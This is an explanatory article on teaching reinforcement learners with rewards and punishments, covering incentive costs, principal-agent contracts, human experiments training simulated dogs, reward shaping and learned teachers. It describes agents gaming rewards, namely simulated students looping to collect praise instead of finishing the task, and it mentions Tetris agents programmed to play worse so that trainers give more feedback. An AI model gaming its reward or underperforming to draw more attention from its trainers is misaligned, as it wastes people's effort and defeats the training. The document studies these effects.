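# Agents that reward or punish other agents to change what they learn, and who pays for it

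## How one agent can motivate another, and four ways to account for the cost

Teaching by reward means rewarding or punishing another agent to change what it does later. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The agent that gives the rewards and punishments is the teacher, and the agent that learns from them is the student. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "evaluative feedback" for the human form of this teaching, with examples ranging from parents who scold to nations that impose sanctions. It also notes that such teaching sometimes costs the teacher something. When teacher and student are both programs, it is harder to settle how much the teaching costs and who bears the cost, because a reward in a program is only a number.

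Most of the theory comes from computer scientists, who have worked out how a student can learn from rewards, and economists, who have worked out how to pay someone whose interests differ from the payer's.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that can be negative. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and it tries to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

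Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts.

The agent does not know beforehand which actions bring reward, so it has to explore by sometimes trying an action it does not currently rate best. A common rule, called epsilon-greedy, is to take the best-rated action most of the time and a random one with a small probability epsilon. If epsilon is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the lower-rated one in one step out of twenty on average.

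Two kinds of learner come up again and again. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and η the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. Murphy works through a chain of three states in which only the last step gives a reward, of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With each episode (one run of the task from start to finish), the reward affects the estimate for one more state, starting from the last. The estimate for the last state becomes 1 after the first episode, the estimate for the middle state becomes 0.9 after the second, and the estimate for the first state becomes 0.81 after the third.

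A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities in its policy directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, it plays an episode and adds up the reward that followed each action. It then makes each action more likely in proportion to that sum, or less likely if the sum is negative. The sums vary a lot from one episode to the next, so learning can be slow.

Neither rule makes any use of where the reward came from, and this gives a teacher its opening.

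### What a payment has to cover

Call the reward that the student gets from its task the environment reward, and anything the teacher adds an incentive. The student then learns from the total:

total reward = environment reward + incentive

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum, with one term for each other agent that gives the student an incentive.

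Suppose the teacher wants the student to do a particular thing, the target behaviour. Let c be the student's cost of doing it, compared with the best alternative, and let g be the teacher's gain. If c is above zero, the student will not do it unprompted, however large g is, because g goes to the teacher. If the teacher offers a payment p, the student gains p − c and the teacher gains g − p. The payment works if p is at least c and is worth giving if p is at most g, so a suitable payment exists whenever g is at least c. The joint gain is g − c whatever the payment, and p only determines how the two divide it. In one of the games that Yang and colleagues study, pulling a lever costs the student 1 and opens a door worth 10 to the teacher. Any payment from 1 to 10 will work. A payment of 2 leaves the student 1 ahead and the teacher 8 ahead.

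With a threat, the teacher will impose a punishment larger than c unless the student does the target behaviour. Complying costs the student c and refusing costs it more, so it complies and is left at −c. The teacher keeps the whole of g and pays nothing, because it never has to carry out the punishment. If it did, punishing would usually cost it something too. Under a threat, g no longer has to be at least c. A teacher that can threaten for free will therefore demand a behaviour that costs the student 5 and brings the teacher 1, which a teacher that had to pay would not buy, and the pair will be 4 worse off in total.

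### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of agents with conflicting interests. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

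Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The player gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but either could then gain by defecting.

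When the game is played for many rounds, it has other equilibria, including one in which each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Ordinary learners usually don't reach them. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of policy-gradient learners, each of which in effect treated the other as part of its environment. Over 50 training runs, the average reward ended at −1.98 per round, almost exactly the reward for mutual defection.

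In the terms of the last section, cooperating costs a player c = 1 and brings the other g = 2, so a payment between 1 and 2 ought to change the outcome. Yang and colleagues derive what such a payment does to a policy-gradient student in this game. At each update its probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

(reward for cooperating) − (reward for defecting) − 1

where both rewards are incentives from the teacher and the 1 is c. With no incentives the probability therefore keeps falling. An incentive of exactly 1 for cooperating stops the fall but does not reverse it, and anything above 1 makes the student cooperate more, the faster the larger it is. Only the difference between the two incentives matters. A teacher that gives 1.5 for either move has wasted its money. And by the same formula, though Yang and colleagues allow only positive incentives, a fine of 1.5 for defecting would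 push the student exactly as hard as a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating. The learning is the same and the bill is very different.

### Four accounts of the cost

Take a teacher that defects and wants the student to cooperate, and let the incentive be 1.5. The student's behaviour is the same under every method of funding, but the final balances are not:

| Who bears the cost | Teacher | Student | Outside funder | Sum |
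|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive, both defect | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| The teacher pays | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| An outside budget pays | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| The student bears it, under threat of a fine | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

When the teacher pays the full amount out of its own reward, the incentive is a transfer, and here both sides do better than under mutual defection. With an outside budget, the teacher keeps the whole benefit and a third party pays, such as a sponsor or a public authority. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses this account to study two learners in a shared game. The payments come from a benevolent outsider that wants the learners to do well and wants to spend as little as possible to achieve this. Under the threat, the student pays, and at −3 it is worse off than if nobody had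 tried to teach it. In the last row, the program adds 1.5 to the student's reward without subtracting it anywhere else.

That last account fits some real cases. Ho and colleagues distinguish feedback that uses food or comfort, which someone has to supply, from praise, smiles and frowns. A kind word may be valuable to the person who hears it and require almost nothing from the speaker, whereas somebody has to provide money or computing time.

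In a simulation, the programmer chooses among these accounts, and the same method can be used with more than one. Yang and colleagues multiply the incentives given by a weight and subtract the result from the objective that the teacher uses to set them. They set the weight to 1 in the game with the lever and the door, which makes the incentive a transfer, and to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. In a third game, about gathering apples, the weight is 0.0001, so an incentive of 2 costs the teacher 0.0002 and is practically free. They chose the weights with training in mind, because a high weight at the start drives the incentives to zero before either agent has learned what they do, while a weight of 0 may lead to large rewards that serve no purpose.

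These reasons are sensible, but they affect how one should read the results. When nobody pays for the incentives, a total that includes them will rise simply because the program has added reward. In the last row of the table, the two players' payoffs from the game still sum to −3, as in the three rows above. Environment reward is the safer measure of improvement, but even that leaves out what the incentives would have cost if someone had needed to fund them. Ivanov and colleagues similarly object that reward shaping, the common practice of adjusting learners' reward functions from outside, assumes a freedom to intervene that a designer would rarely have and overlooks what the interventions cost.

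### The principal-agent problem, and a student that cannot read the offer

Economists have studied paid motivation for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal (the teacher) wants an agent (the student) to put effort into a task. Their interests diverge because the agent has to make the effort, while the principal enjoys the result. The principal cannot see the effort, only the outcome, which depends partly on luck, so it has to pay by outcome. Before the agent acts, the principal offers a contract that states a payment for each possible outcome. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues adopt, no payment may be negative, so the principal cannot fine the agent. This rule is called limited liability.

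Hidden effort raises the price. One decision from an example of theirs shows how. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and leads to the good outcome nine times in ten. Slacking costs nothing and leads to the good outcome one time in ten. If the principal could see effort, a payment of 0.8 would be enough. Paying a bonus b for the good outcome, it needs 0.9b − 0.8 to be at least 0.1b, since a slacker sometimes collects the bonus by luck, and that requires a bonus of 1. The expected payment is then 0.9, and the agent keeps 0.1 above its cost. The principal values the good outcome at about 1.56, so it still comes out ahead, with 0.5 on average instead of the 0.16 it would get from an unpaid slacker. (Finding the cheapest contract in general is a subject of its own.)

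All of this assumes an agent that reads the contract, works out what it would get from each action and picks the best one. A student that learns by trial and error instead changes its behavior only after it has taken an action, received the reward and updated its policy.

For example, suppose a Q-learner cares only about the next reward, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.1. It can stay put for a reward of 0 or pull a lever, which it has learned brings −1. A teacher then starts paying 2 per pull, so that each pull brings +1. The economists' agent would pull at once. The Q-learner at first pulls only when it explores, about one step in twenty, and each paid pull closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the new value. It needs seven paid pulls, or about 140 steps, before it prefers the lever, and the teacher pays 14 in total. If the teacher pays only 1.1 per pull, the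 Q-learner needs 23 paid pulls, or about 460 steps, and the total rises to about 25. Any payment above c works equally well on a student that calculates, but a student that learns switches sooner when the payment exceeds c by more.

Threats also work differently here. Suppose the teacher fines the same learner 2 for staying put. Seven fines are again enough to change its preference, but this takes only seven or eight steps because the learner stays put nearly all the time. The threat always has some cost, though. The learner has to be fined to learn from it, and because it keeps exploring, the teacher has to keep fining it on about one step in twenty.

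The two sorts of student are not always distinct. Ivanov and colleagues train a Q-learner that observes the contract along with the state, and a student with enough experience of different offers could in principle respond to a new one straight away. Otherwise, the teacher faces a delay too. As Yang and colleagues point out, an incentive affects the student's behaviour only after many updates, usually several episodes later, whereas the teacher bears any cost at once.

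The behaviour stops quickly by comparison. Ho and colleagues observe that a student which treats feedback simply as reward to maximise should return to its old valuation once the feedback ends. After long training at 2 per pull, the Q-learner at the lever would need only seven unrewarded pulls to prefer staying put again, which would take seven or eight steps because it now pulls the lever almost every step. A teacher of such a student has to keep rewarding the behaviour to maintain it.

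## People training a simulated dog with praise and scolding

A two-year-old who gets a sweet for using the toilet might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it was the right thing to do because it pleased the parents. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues call the first interpretation reinforcement and the second communication, and investigate which one people have in mind when they teach.

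### Two models of the student

The reward-maximising student treats feedback as something to collect, just as the Q-learner at the lever did with its payments.

The action-signalling student treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. It keeps a list of all the policies the teacher might have in mind, with a probability for each. When it gets feedback f, a number between −1 and 1, it multiplies the probability of each policy that would have prescribed the action it just took by 1/(1 + e^(−2f)), and the probability of every other policy by 1/(1 + e^(2f)). Then it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In each state, it takes the action for which the policies prescribing it have the highest total probability.

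Suppose the student can move up or right and initially gives each move a 50% probability of being correct. It moves up and receives mild praise of 0.5. This multiplies the odds in favour of up by e, about 2.7, and raises its probability to 73%. The same praise again raises it to 88%. Feedback of 0 doesn't change the probabilities, so this student continues as before when the teacher stops responding, whereas the Q-learner soon stopped pulling the lever.

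### A loop that earns praise

For a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both students respond to praise in the same way. They respond differently when a task has several steps and the student can go back. Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of garden tiles, where a simulated dog starts at the bottom left and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds. The target behaviour is to go up twice and then right twice.

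Suppose the owner praises the dog (+0.5) for each step along the path towards the house and for each step out of the flowerbeds, scolds it (−0.5) for stepping into them, and gives it a biscuit (+1) for entering the house. All of this feedback is accurate as information about each step. A reward-maximising dog on the last tile before the house can go in, collect 1 and end the day. It can also step down into the flowerbed (−0.5), left onto the path (+0.5), up (+0.5) and right (+0.5), which returns it to the same tile with a net gain of 1 and the biscuit still available.

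If the dog's discount factor is 0.9, looping forever is worth about 2.1 from that tile and the biscuit in the house is worth 1, so the dog never goes in. Below about 0.83, looping is worth less than the biscuit, so the dog goes home. If the praise were food, the owner would have to keep supplying it for as long as the dog looped.

A positive reward cycle is a route that departs from the target behaviour, returns to where it began, and is worth more to the student than doing what the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues prove that a fixed schedule of feedback containing such a cycle cannot teach the target behaviour to a reward-maximising student, because the student settles on whatever is worth most to it, which is not the target behaviour.

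The owner can break the cycle by praising less. At 0.1 per correct step, the loop comes to −0.2. Harsher punishment is less dependable here, because even a shock worth −1, the bottom of the scale in the experiments, leaves the loop at +0.5. (Programmers who add reward in advance can choose a form of it that never creates cycles.)

The action-signalling dog gains nothing by repeating the loop for more praise, because it has already learned that those steps were correct.

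### What people did in the garden

Ho, Littman and colleagues reported the first experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* in 2015. They showed 39 people 24 different dogs, each making one move, which together covered every move from every tile. After each move, the participant set a slider that ranged from a mild shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The test was the total feedback for a six-step loop that went up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the flowerbeds. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. They are unlikely to have expected the scoldings to cancel the praise, since 35 of them said elsewhere that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all.

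The communication account does not describe everyone, though. In the 2019 reanalysis, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. This fits neither account and makes it even easier for the dog to keep earning rewards by moving in a loop. The remaining eight fell into small groups.

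The feedback scale mixed clear reinforcers, such as a shock, with clear messages, such as "good dog", so one might object that the result proves little. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only words. The results were about the same, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group producing positive cycles.

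People might withdraw praise as the dog improves. In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people trained a single dog that followed a script. It improved over five days, was perfect for two, and walked the six-step loop on the eighth. Their feedback for the loop still totaled +0.67 on average, and 24 people gave a positive total. When the later paper extended the run of perfect days to seven, with 41 new participants, the average total dropped to +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This drop is the best evidence in these experiments for the reinforcement account, because a teacher weaning a student off rewards would do roughly the same. But people withdrew praise slowly and were still praising correct steps at the end.

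In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned from the feedback. There were three groups of 180 people, and each person taught one of six kinds of student for ten simulated days. Four kinds maximised reward, and two read feedback as a signal about their actions. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the dogs that read feedback as a signal went into the house consistently. Among the maximisers, those that planned ahead with a map of the garden did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that kept earning praise. People did not cut their praise when a dog started looping, and in the first group they gave the planning dogs slightly more. The third group taught a simulated four-year-old called Alex instead of a dog, with similar results.

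In simulations, a teacher that scolded wrong turns and gave a reward only for reaching the house taught all six kinds of student within the ten days, so the difficulty of the task does not explain these results. Most participants did not find this method, although it was available to them.

These experiments are good evidence that people do not design feedback for a reward maximiser. They are weaker evidence that people intend it as a message, because feedback that suits a reward maximiser badly may not work well as a message either. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, tested this intention more directly. They had 243 people guide a learner towards one of 64 objects, which differed in six features such as colour and shape, by rating each choice from "very bad" to "very good". On the fourth choice, every learner picked an object that shared two features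 with the target. Some learners had already got one of these features, the shape, right twice, while for others both were new.

A teacher who judged only the object's value, or only its closeness to the target, would have rated these choices the same. On a scale from −2 to 2, people gave learners who had kept the shape an average of −0.27 and those with two new features −1.32. So people were responding to what the learner seemed to believe, though how they did so is less certain. Sarin and Cushman attribute the pattern to teachers first consolidating what the learner already knows, but they had also described a teacher that gives the most information at each step, which would have produced the opposite order.

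### Short-sighted students

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, got a result that seems to contradict all this. Their dog starts next to its home, which is at the right-hand end of a four-tile corridor, and the teacher wants it to learn to head right from every tile. If the dog goes straight home, it never visits the far tiles and never learns what to do there. The teacher must therefore first reward it for walking the wrong way, then undo that lesson on the way back.

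The analysis included 305 people, who each trained three simulated dogs for up to 40 steps per dog. The screen showed each dog's current estimates and plans.

| Student | Dogs trained successfully | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 56% | 18.3 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 51% | 18.9 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 42% | 18.5 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 28% | 17.2 |
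| Action-signalling | 35% | 17.6 |

The Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 was significantly easier to teach than the action-signalling dog. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect their students to be short-sighted.

That is compatible with most of what the garden experiments found. A student with a discount factor of 0 ignores all later feedback, so it cannot be lured into a loop. Like the action-signalling student, it treats each reward as a judgment of the action it has just performed. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that the two models can only diverge if the student gives weight to future feedback.

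Chuang and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of teaching the action-signalling dog to how hard it is to undo earlier feedback. Their version of this student in effect adds up all the feedback it has received for an action. After three full rewards for going left on a tile, the dog needs three full punishments to become indifferent and a fourth to choose another direction. The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0, one full punishment lowers the estimate for going left from about 1 to −0.8, and the dog immediately chooses another direction.

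*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, supports this explanation. It includes a second action-signalling dog that averages its feedback instead of adding it up. This dog is mathematically a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate that shrinks with every visit. People successfully trained only 26% to 27% of these dogs, compared with 47% to 51% of the Q-learners that had the same discount factor and a fixed learning rate of 0.9. The two kinds of dog differ only in how fast new feedback overwrites old, so the corridor result largely reflects how the dogs forget earlier feedback and does little to settle whether people reinforce or communicate.

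People's wrong assumptions probably don't explain the whole difference between students. Chuang and colleagues claim they do, based on a proof that an ideal teacher would need the same number of steps for every student in the table, 11 on average. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while the participants' slider stopped at −1 and 1. Within those limits, some students were probably harder to teach, whatever the teacher believed about them.

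Some engineers have built student agents on the assumption that people's feedback is a judgment of the student's actions. *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, describes a framework called TAMER, in which the student predicts how a person would rate each possible action and takes the one with the best rating. It does not add up future feedback, on the grounds that a person judging an action has already considered where it leads. The drawback, as Ho and colleagues note, is that a short-sighted student cannot carry what it has learned over to later actions, so the teacher has to comment on more of its behaviour.

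### Rewards for things that have not happened yet

A reward can also arrive too early. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was an ordinary Q-learner in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The players could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described the rewards as feedback.

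Many players used rewards, which were meant as feedback, to hint at what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was sitting empty on the shelf, where no correct step could have left it, because they wanted Sophie to pick it up. But a Q-learner credits a reward to its last action, which may have been turning towards the shelf or putting the wrong thing down. The reward could not reinforce picking up the object because Sophie had not done that yet.

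All but one of the players eventually taught Sophie the recipe. On average, about 70% of their rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. The people in the garden, who had to respond to every move, rewarded and punished about equally.

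### What the feedback costs the person

Teachers in these experiments give a biscuit by clicking, so nobody pays for the rewards themselves. Teaching does take time and attention, and the researchers pay $1 for judging 24 dogs in the garden, $2 for training three in the corridor and $5 to $10 for an attempt at the cake. Ho and colleagues explicitly leave the burden on the teacher out of their models, though they expect teachers to lose motivation if they see little progress for a long time. Chuang and colleagues give their ideal teacher a fixed penalty of 1 per step, regardless of the size of the reward.

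Players in the study by Thomaz and colleagues gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. The researchers had expected players to tire and give less feedback over time, but several players said they gave more once they realised it was working. In the garden, the number of responses could not fall, but their size did. Over the long run of perfect days, feedback for correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day, from roughly 0.9 at the start to about 0.4 on day 12.

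Agents can also affect how much feedback they get. Knox and colleagues had people train TAMER agents to play Tetris, and programmed some of the agents to play worse whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. These agents got more feedback overall, which took more of their trainers' attention, but it is unclear whether they learned any better from it.

### The fewest steps an ideal teacher needs

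To judge how much of this effort is avoidable, it helps to know how fast a perfect teacher could be. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) work this out in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*. Their teacher knows the student's learning rule, sees all its estimates and can give a reward of any size. They measure speed as the expected number of steps until the student's policy exactly matches the target policy, in the worst case over starting estimates, targets and environments.

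Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. D is the number of steps needed to reach the most remote state, ε the chance that the student explores instead of taking its preferred action, and p the probability of the least likely move the environment allows.

| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| State, action, reward and next state | S |
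| Everything except the action | S(A − 1) |
| The reward, and which of the possible next states occurs | about SAH × (1/(1 − ε))^D |
| Only the reward | about SAH × (1/((1 − ε)p))^D |

In the first row, the teacher puts the student in each state once, makes it take the right action, and gives a reward large enough to give that action the highest estimated value. The reward may have to be very large. For example, if the right action has an estimated value of 0, its best rival has 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and only the next reward counts, the reward has to be more than 50.

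If the student chooses its own actions, it may rank the right one last. The teacher then has to punish the other A − 1 actions one at a time, waiting for the student to try each. Exploration can lead the student to the right action early, but it does not help in the worst case because the student may also waste a visit on an action the teacher has already punished.

The next two rows are much larger because the teacher can no longer place the student directly in a chosen state. It has to lead the student to a remote state before it can teach anything there, and in the worst case a single exploratory step on the way ruins the episode. The student then completes a route of D steps with probability (1 − ε)^D. For a route of ten steps and an ε of 0.1, the teacher needs about three attempts per visit. If the teacher controls only the reward and each correct step also has only a 50% chance of working,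 it needs about 2,900.

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that comes close to these limits. The teacher first rewards the student for following a route to a remote state, even if the route goes against the target policy, and then teaches the right action there. It teaches the states in an order that keeps later routes from passing through finished ones. In the corridor, a small example of this, a teacher that has to walk the dog to the far end and back needs 11 steps, compared with four, one for each tile, if it could set the dog down on any tile.

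When every state is reasonably easy to reach, a teacher that controls only the reward needs on the order of SAH steps. The best guarantee for a student learning alone is larger by a factor of about H², but the two are not strictly comparable because that guarantee is only for a nearly optimal policy. Demonstration is even faster, because the student does not have to try wrong actions to rule them out. However, the teacher must be able to perform the task, and a person generally can't show a dog how to fetch a ball in its mouth.

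All these figures are in steps, so a reward of 50 adds no more to the ideal teacher's total than a reward of 1. The teacher also stops as soon as the student has the right policy. That policy then stays fixed, so the teacher needs no further steps to maintain it.

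## Teachers trained to speed up a student at its own task

A teacher's job is easier when it only wants the student to do well at the student's own task. The student gives up nothing, so the teacher doesn't need to compensate it, and any added reward only has to help the student find good behaviour sooner. But the reward can distract the student from the task, as praise did with the dogs that walked in loops.

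### Reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of added reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the student moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of its environment reward,

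F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) uses the example of a bicycle on a road with four positions and a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the road has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions, a forward move has a reward of 2 and a backward move −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, a forward move between positions still has a reward of 2, but a backward move has a reward of −4. Going forward and back then gives a total of −2, the same as without any added reward.

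The added rewards come to 9 on any trip from the first position to the goal, however many detours the bicycle makes, because the potentials in between cancel. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) give the general version in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the discounted sum of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The student can't change that sum, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes the potentials stay fixed during training.

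Because of the same cancellation, a teacher cannot use potential-based shaping to make a student prefer a different task. For example, the teacher could give a high potential to the state that follows the lever pull, so that the student that loses 1 by pulling would collect a reward on getting there. But the student would lose that added reward by the end of the episode and would still be 1 worse off for pulling.

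Shaping can still save the student time. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a Q-learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no such rewards but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Shaping therefore gives the student a head start, and how much it helps depends on how good the potentials are.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a small grid where the student sees only nearby squares and must get through a single gap in a line of lava. Potentials based on the shortest walkable route made learning faster. Potentials based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. The potentials were negative on the way to the goal, and zero in the lava because the episode ends there. A student halfway across therefore got about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and only about +0.12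 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is still worse overall because it forfeits the reward for reaching the goal, but a beginner has not learned that yet. In another 20 runs, the student got a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for retreating, and it never learned the task.

### Advice delivered as punishment

Designers often don't know good potentials, but they may have an agent that has already learned the task. Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, proposed that such an agent advise the student by changing the student's reward, so that the student needs no special mechanism for taking advice.

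In Reid's game, a hunter on a grid chases prey that moves at random, and loses 1 for every step until it catches it. The teacher was a Q-learner that had played 20,000 episodes. It then fined a new hunter according to one of three rules:

- 10 for any move other than the one the teacher rated best
- 10 only for the move the teacher rated worst of the four
- an amount proportional to how far the chosen move fell short of the best one, by the teacher's estimates

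Reid reports the gains as learning curves, without numbers. Fining every departure from the teacher's choice greatly sped up early learning, but progress levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes, and a hunter without a teacher eventually did better. Reid attributes this to the teacher continuing to punish departures that were improvements. A shortcut that saves two steps gains the hunter 2 but incurs a fine of 10. If the teacher's policy had been perfect, a hunter that copied it would never have been fined, and the best policy would have stayed the best. With an imperfect teacher, the fines change the task into imitating the teacher.

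Penalizing only the worst moves gave a smaller boost but did less harm later, because a competent hunter rarely makes those moves. Reid considers this the most useful rule.

When the teacher also rewarded the best move, learning slowed severely and may have stopped. Reid guesses that the hunter ignored the prey and went back to places where it had been rewarded before, much like the dogs that never went into the house.

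The fines in this game reduce the student's reward and take nothing from the teacher. Reid does not account for the effort of giving feedback, although the teacher must comment on every step under the proportional rule.

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) earlier studied teachers that can tell the student which action to take, but only a limited number of times. In Pac-Man, the student trained for 1,000 episodes, and the teacher could give advice 1,000 times in total, about half the number of steps in one good episode. The teacher did better when it saved its advice for states where the choice of action mattered a lot, and better still when it gave advice only if the student was about to make a mistake in such a state. This last method required the student to announce its next move, but a teacher that predicted the move instead, with about 80% accuracy, sometimes did just as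 well.

This sort of advice changes which actions the student tries but not its rewards, so a student can outperform its teacher. Reid's strictest teacher, by contrast, would keep penalizing a student that did so. In Pac-Man, some students had a better description of the game than their teachers, good enough to score about 3,800 points per episode instead of 2,600. They learned faster with well-timed advice and then overtook the teachers.

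### A teacher that learns from its students

Reid suggested replacing the fixed rules with a teacher that learns how to guide. Muslimani, Lewandowski and colleagues (2023) built a general version of such a teacher in *Reinforcement Teaching*. The teacher is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and its environment is the student's learning process. At each step, the teacher chooses a setting, the student trains with it for a while, and the teacher observes the result.

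The teacher could adjust the student's reward function, but in the experiments it adjusted the student's starting position, the range of goals it practised on, or its learning rate. The students learned from their usual rewards or from labelled examples, and the teacher gave them no incentives. The "reinforcement" in the name therefore refers to what the teacher receives.

To choose well, the teacher needs to know what the student has learned so far. That knowledge is stored in the student's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but even a small neural network in these experiments had 19,000 of them. Muslimani and colleagues have the teacher look at the student's behaviour instead. They take a random batch of situations and pair each one with what the student does or predicts in it. A neural network turns each pair into a list of numbers, then pools the lists into one short list,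 called an embedding, which is the teacher's state. The teacher learns this network along with its policy.

The teacher loses 1 per step until the student reaches a set level of performance, which ends the episode. This favours fast teaching, but a helpful choice and a harmful one both cost 1 at the time. Muslimani and colleagues therefore add learning progress, the change in the student's performance m:

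teacher's reward = −1 + m(after) − m(before)

If the student's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the teacher gets −0.9, and if it falls to 0.2, the teacher gets −1.1. Learning progress is itself a potential-based reward, with the student's performance as the potential, so it gives the teacher quicker feedback without changing its aim. (The match is only approximate when the teacher discounts later rewards, because the formula leaves out the discount factor.)

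In the first experiments, the students were a Q-learner in a maze, a neural network in a four-room grid, and another that controlled a simulated robot arm. The teacher in the maze learned to start new students near the goal, then further away as they improved. The table gives the area under the student's learning curve, averaged over ten runs. A larger area means the student learned faster or ended up performing better.

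| Task | Full method | Teacher sees raw parameters | Teacher gets no learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 61.6 | 66.6 | 59.1 |
| Four rooms | 23.0 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| Robot arm | 34.8 | 16.1 | 18.1 |

The raw parameters work well enough in the maze, where they are a small table of Q-values, but they work badly when the student is a neural network.

In a second set of experiments, the student was a network learning to classify data, and the teacher could double, halve or keep the student's learning rate after each update. After practising on 200 students, the teacher brought new students to 99% accuracy in about 200 updates. A teacher that saw only the elapsed time and the student's accuracy needed about 300, and an untrained teacher needed more than 350. With the learning-progress reward, 100 practice students were enough.

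This kind of teaching takes a lot of computation because each practice student must be fully trained from scratch. The teacher also learns by trial and error, and it needs a new student each time it tries a different way to start a beginner. It can't simply choose whatever helps the student most right now. Muslimani and colleagues point out that the learning rate that brings the largest immediate improvement can leave the student much worse off at the end.

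Somebody has to pay for the computing used to train the teacher, though nobody has to fund any incentives. In the maze, the teacher's training involved 300 students, each trained for up to 1,000 episodes, for a total of up to 300,000 episodes, not counting the tests of the students' performance. If the trained teacher then saved each new student 500 episodes, it would need to teach up to 600 students to make up for its own training.

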